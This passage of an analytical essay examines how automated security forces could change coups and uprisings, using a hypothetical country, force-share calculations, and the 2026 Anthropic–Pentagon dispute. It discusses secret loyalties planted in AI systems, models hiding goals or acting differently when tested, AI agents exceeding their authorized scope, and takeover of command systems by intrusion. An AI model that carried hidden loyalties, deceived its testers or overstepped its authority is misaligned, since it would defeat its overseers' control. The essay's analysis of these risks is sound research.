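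Roff considered the objection that a ruler also needs bureaucracies staffed by people. She replied that no one had yet seen a system of oppression that did not rely on fickle human beings. This answers only part of the objection, because machines that replace riot police don't collect taxes or keep the power stations running, and an official who works under threat can still work badly. Roff also conceded that people might eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror, but argued that a leader with free resources or foreign aid could last long enough to attract imitators.

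A reader's comment below her post describes a nearer possibility that needs no autonomy. Remotely operated riot robots would require fewer people than riot police, and digital records would let superiors monitor each operator closely. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could control them. In Belmora, this might mean replacing 8,000 riot police with 500 operators in two guarded buildings. The automated share would still be zero, but an operator who wanted to refuse would be under guard and away from the crowd.

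*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, extends the argument to the whole state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can run robots that fully replace soldiers. It calls such systems *singularly loyal* if they obey one person or small group over laws and institutions. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. A singularly loyal workforce would end that dependence. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could take over the strikers' jobs, and a ruler could replace the allies who had helped him take power.

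Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect machines to be loyal to one person by default, since officials and the public would press for systems that follow the law. They see several ways this pressure could fail. In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. This gap could go unnoticed until the two conflict. If the law came first, the robots would have to judge whether an order is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which courts and parliament disagree, and commanders may not want to trust them with that.

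*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how a similar outcome could arise without anyone planning to seize power. In its account, human security forces connect a government to its people in two ways. A government cannot do too much harm to its forces or the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as organizations or as individuals. AI would weaken both connections, and better surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government.

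Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer depends on its citizens to an oil exporter that lives on revenue from abroad. Because the exporter does not need its citizens' taxes, it has less need to listen to them. A state that needed neither their taxes nor their military service could ignore them more safely still. States might automate for ordinary reasons, such as competition with other states, lower costs and officials who don't take bribes. Fujimoto and Benz apply this reasoning to armies, where refusing to adopt a superior system may look irresponsible. They point out that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and ask whether military AI can leave room for people to disobey as they did then.

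These arguments rest on incentives and assumed capabilities. Roff's argument requires machines that can do the work of police. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's requires much more, though they note that even a partly automated army could pose a serious danger. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

### A worked example

A calculation shows how the two routes might close at different points. The numbers are only an illustration, and no study has measured them. Suppose Belmora's president needs 40 percent of the state's total force to hold on to power. When the crisis comes, 80 percent of the human units defect and every machine obeys him. The defectors need 30 percent of total force to fight a civil war. If the automated share is *a*, then

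loyal force = *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

defecting force = 0.8(1 − *a*).

With no machines, the president keeps 20 percent of the force and falls. He reaches the 40 percent he needs to stay in power when *a*, the automated share of the force, is 25 percent. The defectors still have the 30 percent they need until *a* passes 62.5 percent.

| Automated share | Loyal force | Defecting force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
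| 0% | 20% | 80% | President falls |
| 10% | 28% | 72% | President falls |
| 25% | 40% | 60% | President holds on, civil war possible |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | President holds on, civil war possible |
| 62.5% | 70% | 30% | President holds on, civil war barely possible |
| 75% | 80% | 20% | President holds on, defectors too weak for a war |

In this example, the route to democracy closes first. Between 25 and 62.5 percent automation, defections that would once have brought down the president instead leave two armed sides, each strong enough to fight. Partial automation may therefore turn transitions into civil wars, before further automation prevents both.

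The same happens if every human unit defects together. The president then has only his machines, which are enough to fight with once they make up 40 percent of the force. The defectors can fight until the automated share passes 70 percent. When an all-human army defects together, no one is left to fight for the ruler, but the same defection in a partly automated army could split it between soldiers and machines.

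War is possible within a certain range because the two thresholds add up to less than the whole force. If the president needed 60 percent to hold on and the defectors needed 50 percent to fight, no division of the force could give both sides enough. Automation would then take the president straight from falling to surviving, with no range in between where war was possible. His threshold could also be much lower than 40 percent. If 20 percent were enough, the loyal fifth of his human units could keep him in power without any machines.

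### How soldiers might respond to the machines

In the example, 80 percent of soldiers defect however many machines the president has, but real soldiers would take the machines into account. The colonel with a threshold of 37.5 percent refuses if he thinks the president has a 30 percent chance of surviving. If he thinks the machines raise that chance to 50 percent, he obeys, and so do other officers who reason as he does.

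A small automated share could then have a large effect. If machines make up 10 percent of the force, the president survives as long as no more than two-thirds of the human units defect. He needs the machines to dissuade only one in six of those who would otherwise have defected. The possibility of civil war could disappear early in the same way. At an automated share of 25 percent, the defectors are too weak to fight if fewer than 40 percent of the human units join them. Both routes could close well before the automated share reaches 62.5 percent, while most of the force is still human and most of it still obeys.

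Automation could also make soldiers less loyal. A colonel who expects robots to replace him has less to gain from the president's survival. If that survival is worth 5 to him instead of 10, he needs to believe the president has about a 55 percent chance of surviving before he will obey. An army that expects to be replaced may move against the president while there are still few machines. Chin and colleagues describe a similar problem for rulers who fill their forces with loyalists, since the officers who stand to lose may strike back before the change is complete. A ruler who could automate quickly or in secret would be exposed to this risk for less time.

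Many of the defectors who refuse to shoot would also be unwilling to fight, especially in a peaceful uprising. If only half of Belmora's defectors would take up arms, their fighting strength falls to the required 30 percent just as the automated share reaches 25 percent, the point at which the president can hold on. That leaves no range in which war is possible, so automating past that point leads to the president's survival instead of a transition. But a soldier's willingness to fight can change. Staying in the barracks carries little risk when the president is about to fall. If he survives and begins arresting everyone who stayed there, some of them may decide that they are safer fighting.

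The formulas also treat machines and soldiers as interchangeable. Suppose 10 percent of Belmora's force must be human because machines can't do its work, such as questioning detainees or running a checkpoint. That is 4,000 people in a force equivalent to 40,000. At an automated share of 50 percent, the force includes 20,000 people, and the loyal fifth of them is 4,000, just enough. At 75 percent, only 2,000 loyal people remain, so the president controls four-fifths of the total force but has too few people for the work machines can't do. Better machines would reduce the number of people he needs. The outcome therefore depends on both the machines' share of the force and which jobs they can do.

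Location and equipment also matter. Drones over the capital are little help against a brigade that controls a port 300 kilometers away, and an army with tanks and aircraft can do more damage than its share of the force suggests. The thresholds of 25 and 62.5 percent are not estimates for any real country, but two conclusions apply more generally. A ruler can benefit from machines long before they replace his whole army, and the most dangerous period for the country may come partway through the transition.

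### What loyal human forces have done to uprisings

Some dictators have already moved closer to a force that will not refuse orders by choosing people whose fortunes depend on the ruler. Chin and colleagues call this *security force personalization*. They scored how far each ruler had personalized his forces each year in dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2010. The score combines five signs: whether the ruler had created a paramilitary force loyal to himself, controlled the security apparatus directly, decided appointments to high military office, purged officers for disloyalty, and promoted them for loyalty.

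Uprisings were less common where forces were more personalized. Nonviolent campaigns with at least 1,000 participants began in 3.8 percent of the years in the sample. An increase of one standard deviation in personalization, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, reduced the yearly risk by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, more than a third of the average risk. Chin and colleagues give two reasons. First, loyal forces break up small protests before they grow, as Turkmenistan's did with a gathering of a few hundred people in July 1995. Second, citizens who expect such forces to shoot stay at home and expect their neighbors to do the same.

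Across 181 campaigns in 81 countries, personalized forces used more repression once an uprising began, even after accounting for how repressive each regime had been in the previous three years. The difference was large in a campaign's first year and close to zero by the fifth. Loyalists can be poor at fighting wars or gathering intelligence, but Chin and colleagues argue that stopping an unarmed crowd mainly requires loyalty. They quote a former mercenary who served in a unit under Muammar Qaddafi's son and recalled that killing three or four people at the front of a crowd in Tripoli made the rest run.

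Personalization also made democracy less likely, though the size of the effect is hard to determine. The main models used by Chin and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in personalization lowers the yearly probability of a democratic transition by 2.2 to 2.3 percent. Such effects are normally given in percentage points, but the average yearly probability was only about 2 percent, so it could not fall by that much in a typical dictatorship. Two of their other models give smaller estimates of just under 1 and about 1.4, which are still large for so rare an event. Personalization still made democracy less likely when they adjusted for any of 40 other factors.

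The democracy estimates cover quiet years as well as years with uprisings. Part of the effect may come from uprisings that never started, so the estimates do not isolate how loyal forces affect the aftermath once a crisis has begun.

Personalization did not protect regimes from coups or armed rebellions, and the estimates suggest it may have made them more likely. Chin and colleagues also found more defection during uprisings where forces were more personalized. They attribute this to favoritism, which divides an army. The units with the best pay and equipment stay with the ruler, while the units he has passed over have little to lose by leaving. In Libya, members of Qaddafi's clan dominated the air force and the senior army leadership and reportedly stayed loyal while other soldiers left. Such a split makes stalemate or civil war more likely than a peaceful transition, though Chin and colleagues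 acknowledge cases where democracy followed.

These findings apply most directly to a force that is only partly automated. Machines would replace the favored guard, and the remaining soldiers would be the units that had lost out. The president would have a dependable core and a resentful army around it, much like the middle rows of the worked example. The deterrent effect could also carry over. If citizens stay at home because they expect enforcers to shoot, a force known never to hesitate might prevent many crises from starting, and neither the soldiers nor the generals would face the choice that Paine and Apolte describe. But citizens would first have to believe that the machines worked, and they might learn that only by seeing them used.

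The comparison is weaker for full automation. The splits in these studies arose because some armed people had lost out, and a force without soldiers has no such people. Machines might therefore affect protest the way personalized forces do, without the same tendency to split. No dictatorship in the data had a fully automated force, so this can't be tested with the estimates.

Human forces are also loyal to a particular ruler, and their position is uncertain when he dies. After Turkmenistan's first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, died in 2006, his successor made a member of his extended family defense minister and kept favoring the clan that he and Niyazov shared. The successor to a ruler with automated forces would need fewer such appointments if the machines accepted his authorization.

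## Who or what could still refuse: technicians, suppliers and the machines themselves

Even a force without soldiers depends on people. Crews load and repair the machines, engineers change their software, and companies sell the parts and the AI models. If enough of these people withheld their work during a crisis, the ruler's machines would eventually stop. The machines might also refuse certain orders if their developers had trained them to.

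### The work that keeps the machines running

Suppose three-quarters of Belmora's force is automated when the crowd fills the square. The table gives rough guesses about what would happen if the people who keep the machines running stopped work.

| Work | Who could withhold it | How soon it would tell | What further automation would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding | Staff who turn "clear the square" into routes, targets and timings | Minutes to hours | The key-holder and anyone who can issue orders in his name |
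| Supplying computing power | Data-center, network and power-station staff | Seconds if the machines need a live connection, much later if their software runs on board | The need for electricity |
| Arming and charging | Depot crews and drivers | Hours to days | Ammunition supply |
| Maintaining | Mechanics and electronics technicians | Days to weeks | Unusual repairs |
| Updating | Engineers who write and approve software | Weeks, or hours if the opposition finds a flaw | Whoever approves the changes |
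| Supplying parts | Factories, importers and foreign governments | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Chips and materials from abroad |

Commanding an army takes more people than it may seem. Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who defended autonomous weapons in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an army divides the work of firing a gun. An officer in the field has an observer request fire, a fire direction center checks the request for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and gun crews carry it out. Bogosian argues that soldiers kill by procedure, without anyone weighing the morality of each death. But each person in the procedure can stall it. Software that plans routes and assigns targets would remove most of these people.

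Technicians would need more time to make a difference. Suppose 5 percent of the working machines break down each day and nobody mends them. After *n* days the share still working is 0.95ⁿ, which is about half after two weeks. As in the earlier example, the president needs 40 percent of the original force to hold on, and a fifth of the human units stay loyal, which gives him 5 percent. He falls below his threshold when

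0.05 + 0.75 × 0.95ⁿ < 0.40,

which happens on day 15. If only 1 percent of the machines break down each day, he has until day 76. The protests that brought down Madagascar's president in 2025 lasted about two weeks, so a strike by technicians could come too late to matter.

Some technicians would probably keep working. If the full staff can repair 5 percent of the fleet each day and a fifth of them stay, the president lasts until day 22. If slightly under half stay, he can hold on indefinitely. A few hundred technicians would also be easier to guard, bribe or threaten than thousands of soldiers. But a technician's disobedience is hard to prove. A mechanic can report that a motor is beyond repair, much as the police captain reported that his trucks would not start, and only another mechanic could tell whether he was lying.

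### Whether automation will always need people

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives a more general reason to doubt that machines can replace a whole force. He argues that today's AI automates only one part of a decision, prediction, by which he means filling in missing information from stored data. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and human judgment become more valuable. Companies get useful results from AI because they work with stable rules, shared technical standards and plenty of data, all of which are scarce in war.

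Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas argued that nobody could test the system's software under realistic conditions before a war. Other military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. A regime crisis usually lasts long enough for programmers to make repairs, so they could also withhold them.

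AI is easier to use in a government's own capital than on a foreign battlefield. The state has maps, cameras and identity records there, and most days are alike. Lindsay expects armies to use AI mainly in settings with more developed institutions. But a regime crisis disrupts those institutions. Officials disagree about who governs, commuters become protesters, and the crowd learns how the machines behave. Somebody then has to decide how many deaths are acceptable to keep a bridge open, and a president can't make every such decision himself.

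The main reply is that advanced AI could take over this supporting work too. Lindsay calls general, superhuman AI "still just science fiction", and his argument is mostly about narrower systems. A system that could diagnose faults, rewrite software, order parts and direct repair robots would replace many of the people he considers essential. It might also handle much of the judgment, and it wouldn't need values of its own if it could predict the president's choices from his earlier decisions. Those decisions may be a poor guide in a crisis unlike any he has faced, though human subordinates would have the same difficulty.

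The strength of this reply depends on the kind of work. AI systems can already carry out some software tasks without continuous direction. Physical upkeep looks harder to automate. The Ukrainian vehicle that held a position for 45 days, for example, needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours. A ruler who automates patrols before repairs will depend for a time on a small, skilled group, and he may have to keep them content as he once did his officers. If he automates repairs as well, he will depend more on whoever sells him the technology.

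### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 gives some evidence of what happens when a supplier sets limits on a government's use of AI. It was between Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the defense department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

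Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, quotes the company as saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. More reliable models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, so that limit might be temporary, but they would not affect the objection to surveillance.

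The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a February statement carried by the radio station WFMD that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company set those limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which can exclude a firm from defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

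Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

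Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. The relevant law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no basis to believe that Anthropic would do so. She noted that on March 4, after the designation, the official whose memorandum justified it had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

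On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law did not require malicious intent. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

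On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely" a supply chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The case was still open in late November, and Morse expected the full court to take it up (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

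Anthropic had much less control over the military's use of Claude than a veto would have given it. The California district court found that the company's restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Replacing a model meant training a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using. Government lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

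A supplier in this position can refuse to sign a contract or deliver the next version, but it can't stop the copies already in use. CNBC reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. Harris and Cho note that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on classified systems. When competitors sell something similar, several suppliers would have to refuse at once to leave a government without a replacement.

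Anthropic estimates that the government's response cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. Even a threat of such losses might persuade another supplier to agree. In Belmora, a president fighting for survival might also seize the company's offices or arrest its engineers. Anthropic could ask judges for protection, and one of the two courts granted it, but a company in a regime crisis might not know which court the police would obey.

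There is also a good argument against giving suppliers more power. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. A company that could switch off Belmora's army would effectively be a key-holder, and it might protect the crowd or sell its help to the president's rival. Anthropic had no such switch, and the dispute concerned contract terms in a country whose government was in no danger of falling.

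### Training a machine to refuse

A limit written into a contract depends on the customer's good faith. Developers can also try to build the limit into the model. O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents refuse orders that break important laws, even when the order comes from the person or government they work for. They are particularly worried about AI "henchmen" that would do illegal work for an official whose human staff might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems not to help with coups, as a safeguard against singular loyalty.

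Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the values and behavior the company aims for in training, takes a similar position. Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. One of the constitution's few absolute rules forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control.

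Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes refusal as nonparticipation, like soldiers staying in their barracks. Claude may decline openly, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. If those at the top of its chain of command are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Training may not achieve these aims. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so a military version might behave differently.

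Bogosian suggests that some of this could happen without a special rule, because a machine able to reason about military rules, its duties and its possible actions would probably be as skeptical of strange or apparently unlawful orders as human soldiers are. Such a machine may recognize these orders as well as soldiers do, but it could still carry them out. Whether it refuses depends on what its developers have trained it to do when it recognizes one.

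A machine too simple to understand a ruler's orders couldn't run a checkpoint, and one that can do police work well may also be able to recognize an illegal order. A ruler who needs a functioning city therefore can't use simpler machines to avoid the risk of refusal, but he can choose a supplier that trains its machines to obey.

### When two authorities both claim to be lawful

Suppose Belmora's election commission declares the president the winner, but the supreme court annuls the result and names the speaker of parliament acting president. The president replies that the court has exceeded its powers. He orders the machines to clear the square, and the speaker orders them to protect it. A rule that machines must obey the lawful commander does not settle which order they should follow, because the two sides disagree about who that commander is.

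The machines' designers could have settled the matter by making the president's authorization valid until he formally hands it over. That rule is clear, but it favors anyone who refuses to leave. They could instead have told the machines to follow the supreme court, but that would have given the president a strong reason to fill the court with allies before the election. If the model decides for itself, its reading of the constitution may determine who governs, and the losing side will suspect whoever trained it.

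Even experienced judges can disagree about such questions. In the Anthropic case, two courts reached opposite results within a month about closely related decisions, and the judges on the Washington court disagreed among themselves. Different laws explain part of the disagreement. A machine in a crisis would have hours to decide instead of months, and both sides would be trying to mislead it.

A rule about which acts to refuse works better here than a rule about which commanders to obey. Shooting unarmed people or arresting every opposition member of parliament may be illegal whoever gives the order, so the machines could refuse without deciding who is president. But the president can divide an illegal plan into orders that look lawful. One fleet might be told to close a street because of a gas leak, another to guard the television station against looters, and a third to escort members of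 parliament to safety. A model would have to connect these orders to recognize the plan, and the president controls much of the information it receives. A lieutenant in the square can see that there is no gas leak, but a machine might have only a map sent by the president's staff.

Claude's constitution sets out criteria beyond legality for judging a bid for power: whether the person is using a fair process or fraud, coercion and evasion of constitutional limits, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret. These criteria would help if a president had plainly falsified the vote count. They would help less if both sides had a plausible legal case, and the rule against seizures of power is meant for flagrant cases.

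Refusing both sides isn't neutral, though it may then seem the safest choice. A standstill lets the president keep the palace, the treasury and the broadcaster if he already holds them, but it helps the speaker if the president's only hope is to disperse the crowd. With the automated three-quarters of the force idle, the human quarter could decide the crisis, so soldiers' refusal, which automation was supposed to make irrelevant, would matter again.

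### Whether rulers can count on obedient machines

Some writers expect AI to serve any state poorly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* doubts that dictators can rely on AI that punishment cannot deter, and expects democratic governments to lose control of it too.

The argument also challenges law-following AI, since it implies that applying legal rules to a machine is a category mistake. But a developer can train a model to avoid illegal acts without being able to punish it, much as an engineer can limit a car's speed without threatening the car. It is harder to make the training work in situations nobody anticipated, whether the trainer is a developer who wants the model to refuse unlawful orders or a ruler who wants it to obey every order.

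Experiments suggest this difficulty is real. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated significantly at the start, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. Most also took violent and nuclear actions, though less often than peaceful ones. In the later study by Xu and colleagues, the risk remained with newer models that reasoned better. Outside simulations, AI agents exceeded their authorized scope several times in 2026.

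Governments have noticed that AI models can refuse requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges at a May hearing on the Anthropic designation described AI models as "unpredictable" and a "black box". The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Customers can see a refusal as a defect even when the developer considers it a safeguard, and those who do will pay to have it removed.

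A ruler has reason to be cautious about using unpredictable machines, but their unpredictability does not protect a crowd, because their errors could as easily increase the killing as reduce it. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. For machine refusal to replace theirs, somebody has to design it, test it and keep the ruler from removing it.

### Why machine refusal may be all or nothing

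Human refusal is usually uneven, at least at first. Suppose Belmora has ten units of equal strength, and each independently refuses an order with a probability of one half. The chance that all ten refuse is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance that all ten obey is the same. In the other 99.8 percent of cases, some units obey and others refuse.

Suppose ten fleets that run copies of one model replace the units. If the copies receive the same order and evaluate it the same way, they all obey or all refuse. The average number of refusals is still five, but the fleets never split. This matters in the earlier example, where the president needs 40 percent of the force to stay in power and his opponents need 30 percent to fight.

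| Result | Ten independent human units | Ten fleets that judge alike |
|---|---|---|
| All obey | 0.1% | 50% |
| Some obey and some refuse | 99.8% | 0% |
| All refuse | 0.1% | 50% |
| President keeps at least four of ten | 82.8% | 50% |
| President keeps four to seven of ten | 77.3% | 0% |

When some human units refuse a president's orders, he usually keeps enough of the force to survive, but in most of those cases the units that refused are also strong enough to fight a civil war. The force can't split this way if one AI model controls all of it, so he keeps either the whole force or none of it. This makes him more likely to lose power, because a single refusal by the model can disable the entire force.

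Real units don't decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, and whole armies have defected together, so real units fall somewhere between the two columns. A brigade that refuses may also join the opposition, whereas a fleet built to refuse passively only stops.

The president can also test his machines before a crisis, which he can't easily do with soldiers. The California district court describes how the Department of Defense and its cloud providers evaluate each Claude model with prompts that imitate real uses. Belmora's security ministry could give one copy a simulated order to clear the square. If the copy refused, the ministry could retrain the model or buy another. By the time of the real order, the chance of refusal might be far below one half. But Parnas's objection to missile defense also applies here, because a test can't include everything about a crisis that hasn't happened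 yet. A model might also behave differently if it recognized the test.

Several things could make the copies act differently. One fleet's cameras may show families with children while another's show a burning police station. Local commanders may add different instructions, and copies may keep different records of earlier events. Many language models also generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The fleets might run models from different suppliers, which a government could arrange through its purchasing rules.

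These differences matter most when an order is hard to judge. Suppose the model refuses any order it estimates is more than 50 percent likely to be illegal, and local conditions move that estimate by up to 10 points. It might put an order to shoot into a peaceful crowd at around 95 percent, so all ten fleets would refuse. It might put an order to close a street at around 50 percent, so some fleets would obey and others would refuse. A president who understood this could avoid the extreme order and give a series of milder ones, each of which some of his machines would carry out.

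Updates could divide the force more sharply. Suppose the president's engineers are removing the rule against firing on unarmed people, and the new version has reached six of the ten fleets when the crisis begins. Those six would fire and the other four would stand idle. The idle fleets could become an opposing army if someone else held a key that they accepted.

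## How command of automated forces could be divided in a crisis

If Belmora's president and chief of staff send opposite orders to a robot built to obey, which order it follows depends on how engineers set up the command system, who holds the credentials it accepts, and who can physically reach the machine. In a regime crisis, these may be controlled by different people with different aims.

### Authority, possession and technical command

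Command of an automated force has three components. *Legal authority* is the right to give orders under the constitution and the law. *Possession* is physical control of the machines and of the places where crews store, charge and repair them. *Technical command* is the ability to send orders that the machines accept. A *key-holder* is anyone who has technical command.

In the earlier dispute between Belmora's president and the speaker of parliament, the speaker has legal authority if the supreme court had the power to name him acting president. The old president's credentials still work, so he has technical command. An army colonel guards the depot where 500 patrol robots charge, which gives him possession. The speaker can declare the president's orders void, but the robots will still accept them. The president can send the robots to the square, but only if the colonel keeps them charged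 and opens the gates. The colonel can disconnect the robots, but he can't make them do anything else.

Physical possession of weapons, control over their use and legal authority are harder to separate in a human army. A rifleman holds his own weapon and decides whether to fire it, and he obeys the president partly because he thinks the president has a right to command. A court ruling that changes his mind about that right can therefore change whether he fires. With machines, a ruling has an effect only if it persuades the few people who hold the credentials, manage them or guard the depots.

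A force can also have more than one key-holder. Under *joint control*, several key-holders must agree before any of the force acts. Under *partitioned control*, each key-holder commands a separate part of it. If Belmora's president and chief of staff fall out, every machine stops under joint control, whereas partitioned control leaves the capital with two armed sides. In 1992, Time magazine described a case of joint control in which Russian President Boris Yeltsin could use his nuclear command set only together with the one held by the military commander Yevgeni Shaposhnikov.

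Outsiders may not know which arrangement a country has. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013) notes that by some accounts Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the general staff must all agree to a nuclear launch, but most informed sources say that any one of them can order it. A Belmoran general might find out only during the crisis whether the president needed his consent.

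### Ways in which command could divide

| Cause | Trigger | Who ends up with what | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fleets | The heads of two armed bodies fall out | Each commands the machines of his own organization | One command system for all fleets, though whoever ran it would have the whole force |
| Disputed succession | The ruler dies or disappears, and no successor has working credentials | Aides, relatives and ministers have whatever access he left them | A successor whose credentials already work |
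| Two claimants to lawful authority | A court, parliament or election body contradicts the ruler | Each claimant commands the fleets whose administrators recognize him | An arbiter whom both sides accepted beforehand |
| Secret loyalty | The hidden commander gives an order | He gets the affected machines, and the official commander keeps the rest | Independent audits of the AI and its training |
| Intrusion | An attacker gets into the command system | The attacker seizes some machines and disables others | Stronger security, and software that differs between fleets |
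| A foreign supplier takes sides | The supplier or its government backs one claimant | That claimant gets updates, parts and perhaps new credentials, while his rival may keep the machines | Local control of credentials and software, with stocks of parts |

Dividing command between separate fleets needs the least new technology. Ministries often buy their own equipment, and many rulers keep rival armed bodies so that none can seize power alone, a practice called counterbalancing. These rulers may do the same with automated forces. Forethought describes how a head of state or senior military official could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard of machines.

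Dividing control of the machines could make civil war possible at a level of automation that seemed to rule it out. In the earlier example, machines made up 75 percent of Belmora's force and all of them obeyed the president, so defectors were too weak to fight. Suppose instead that the president holds the keys only to the machines of the guard and the police, which make up 40 percent of the total force, and the chief of staff holds the keys to the army's machines, which make up 35 percent. The other 25 percent is human, and four-fifths of it defects, as before. If the chief of staff breaks with the president and the human defectors join him, he has 55 percent of the force and the president has 45 percent. Both have enough, since the president needs 40 percent to hold on and his opponents need 30 percent to fight. The chief of staff would have enough with the army's machines alone.

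When two people claim lawful authority, much depends on the officials who keep the list of people whose orders the machines accept. In Belmora, these might be a dozen officials in the defense ministry for the army's machines and another dozen in the interior ministry for the police's. The president and the speaker would each order both offices to remove the other claimant. If both offices chose the same claimant, he would command the whole force, whether or not he had the legal right to. If they chose differently, the force would split between the army and the police, though neither would believe it had rebelled.

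A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its official commander. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely source, though officials and foreign governments could also try to insert one. If AI systems did most of a company's development work, an executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could then pass it on until it reached an army's machines. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought considers such deception basic and easy to detect at present. Auditors might miss a more advanced version if the company's AI was much better than theirs, or if they couldn't examine the training data and code.

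If every machine were secretly loyal to the same commander, that person would control the whole force, and the president would find out only when the crisis came. The force would be divided only if some fleets used AI from another source. Buying from several suppliers therefore limits how much of the force any one of them could take, but it also makes it more likely that the force would split into two armed sides.

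An intruder could divide the force without seizing most of it. Forethought argues that if one company's AI designed most of a military's systems in a hurry, the systems might share software and flaws, and one group could seize or disable many of them at once. The group would need much better cyber capabilities than the defenders, which seems unlikely while many people have access to similar AI, but more likely if a few officials or executives keep the best systems to themselves. A commander who discovered the intrusion could cut the machines' communications, but this would also block his own orders, and for some hours neither side might know how many machines it had.

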